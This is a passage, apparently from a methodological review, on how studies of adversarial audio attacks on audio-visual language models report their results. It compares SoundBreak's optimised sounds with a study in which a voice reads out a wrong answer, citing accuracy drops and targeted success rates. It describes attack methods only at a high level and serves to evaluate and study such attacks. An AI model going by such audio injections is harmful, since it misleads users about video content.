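| Chance level | It shows how much accuracy could be luck | **Not reported**; 25% from the four options |
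| Control perturbation | Any added sound may do some damage | **Not reported** |
| Results by question type | An average can hide opposite effects | **Not reported** |
| Scoring rule | A different rule can change both accuracies | **Not reported** for AVQA |
| Answers the scorer couldn't match | A change of format can look like lost knowledge | **Not reported** |
| Confidence interval | Small drops may be luck | **Not reported**; about ± 1.2 points for the drop |
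| Number of training runs | One optimised sound may be unusual | One result, with fixed seeds |

For a targeted attack, the record should also include the clean target rate.

Some gaps in the last column matter more than others. A confidence interval would hardly matter for a drop of 91.8 points, and the missing counts of lost and gained answers can be estimated closely from the other figures. The control and the scoring details can't be, and without them a reader can't tell how much damage an ordinary loud sound would have done or why accuracy fell so far below chance. Repeated training would show whether the 96% result is typical or lucky.

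Results by question type are worth including because an attack's effect can vary widely between types. On MUSIC-AVQA, misleading speech lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy by 2.08 points on audio questions, 10.76 on visual questions and 13.25 on audio-visual questions. The average, weighted by the dataset's mix of questions, is about 10.7 points. That figure does not show that the attack did the least harm to questions about sound, even though it came through the soundtrack. This may be because most of those questions seem to have only two plausible answers, so a correct guess is more likely.

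Counting unmatched responses, those that contain no recognised sound label, can show whether they explain a drop in accuracy. Chen and Ghadiyaram counted such responses as wrong when they tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 100 AudioSet videos. Misleading speech lowered accuracy from 55% to 23%, while unmatched responses rose from 9 to between 11 and 13, depending on when the speech played. The increase in unmatched responses can therefore explain at most 4 points of the 32-point drop.

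### What recent audio-visual studies report

Few studies attack models through a video's soundtrack and then test them on questions about the video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 peer-reviewed works, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. Wen and colleagues' survey summarises 25 adversarial attacks, most of them on speech recognition and only one on video question answering.

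SoundBreak and the misleading-speech study by Chen and Ghadiyaram are the closest matches. Each table entry covers a whole study, so "partly" means that a figure exists for only some of its results.

| What the study reports | SoundBreak | Misleading-speech study |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked accuracy | Partly: seven attacks on one model | Yes, for every model in the main results |
| Lost and gained answers | No | Partly: for the prompt reminder |
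| Definition of success | Initially correct answers that become wrong | All answers that match the attacker's choice |
| Clean target rate | Not applicable | Yes |
| Control perturbation | No | Partly: noise, unrelated speech and muted speech |
| Results by question type | No | Yes, on two of three benchmarks |
| Scoring rule | Partly: for video descriptions only | Yes, fixed text-matching rules |
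| Unmatched answers | No | Partly: for 100 AudioSet videos |
| Confidence intervals | No | Partly: for human listeners, not model accuracy |
| Repeated runs | No | Yes, but without the spread in the main results |

The controls are the most important difference. In a separate WorldSense test, random noise raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy by 0.33 points, unrelated speech lowered it by 0.41, and a voice reading out a wrong answer lowered it by 28.83. The targeted success rate was 17.67% for untouched videos in the main results. In the separate test, it was 16.00% with noise, 17.06% with unrelated speech, and 64.03% with the misleading voice. The content of the speech mattered, since extra sound alone had almost no effect.

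Chen and Ghadiyaram also tested 1,385 of the WorldSense questions with the added speech muted. The targeted rate was 18.3%. When the voice was so quiet that listeners failed to notice it in 77.3% of their ratings, the rate was 21.9%, only 3.6 points higher.

A control can itself lower accuracy. In the AudioSet test, adding a harmless sentence lowered accuracy from 55% to between 48% and 51%, so some of the 32-point fall under misleading speech may come from adding any speech, whatever it says. The harmless sentence also differed from the misleading one in length and wording, and the size of its effect is uncertain because the test used only 100 videos.

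Neither study reports the correct answers lost and gained under its main attacks, although the researchers must have had each answer to calculate accuracy. Such reporting is practical, since Zhu and colleagues broke down the initially correct answers in their test of misleading on-screen text.

Readers also can't compare the two headline results directly without the missing counts. SoundBreak's 96.03% is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The highest WorldSense rate in the misleading-speech study's main results, 61.39% for Qwen3-Omni-30B, is the share of all answers that matched the attacker's choice. Without the number of correct answers that became wrong, the published accuracies only place that model's rate under SoundBreak's definition between 55% and 100%. The misleading voice may therefore have overturned a larger or smaller share of correct answers than SoundBreak's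 optimised sound did.
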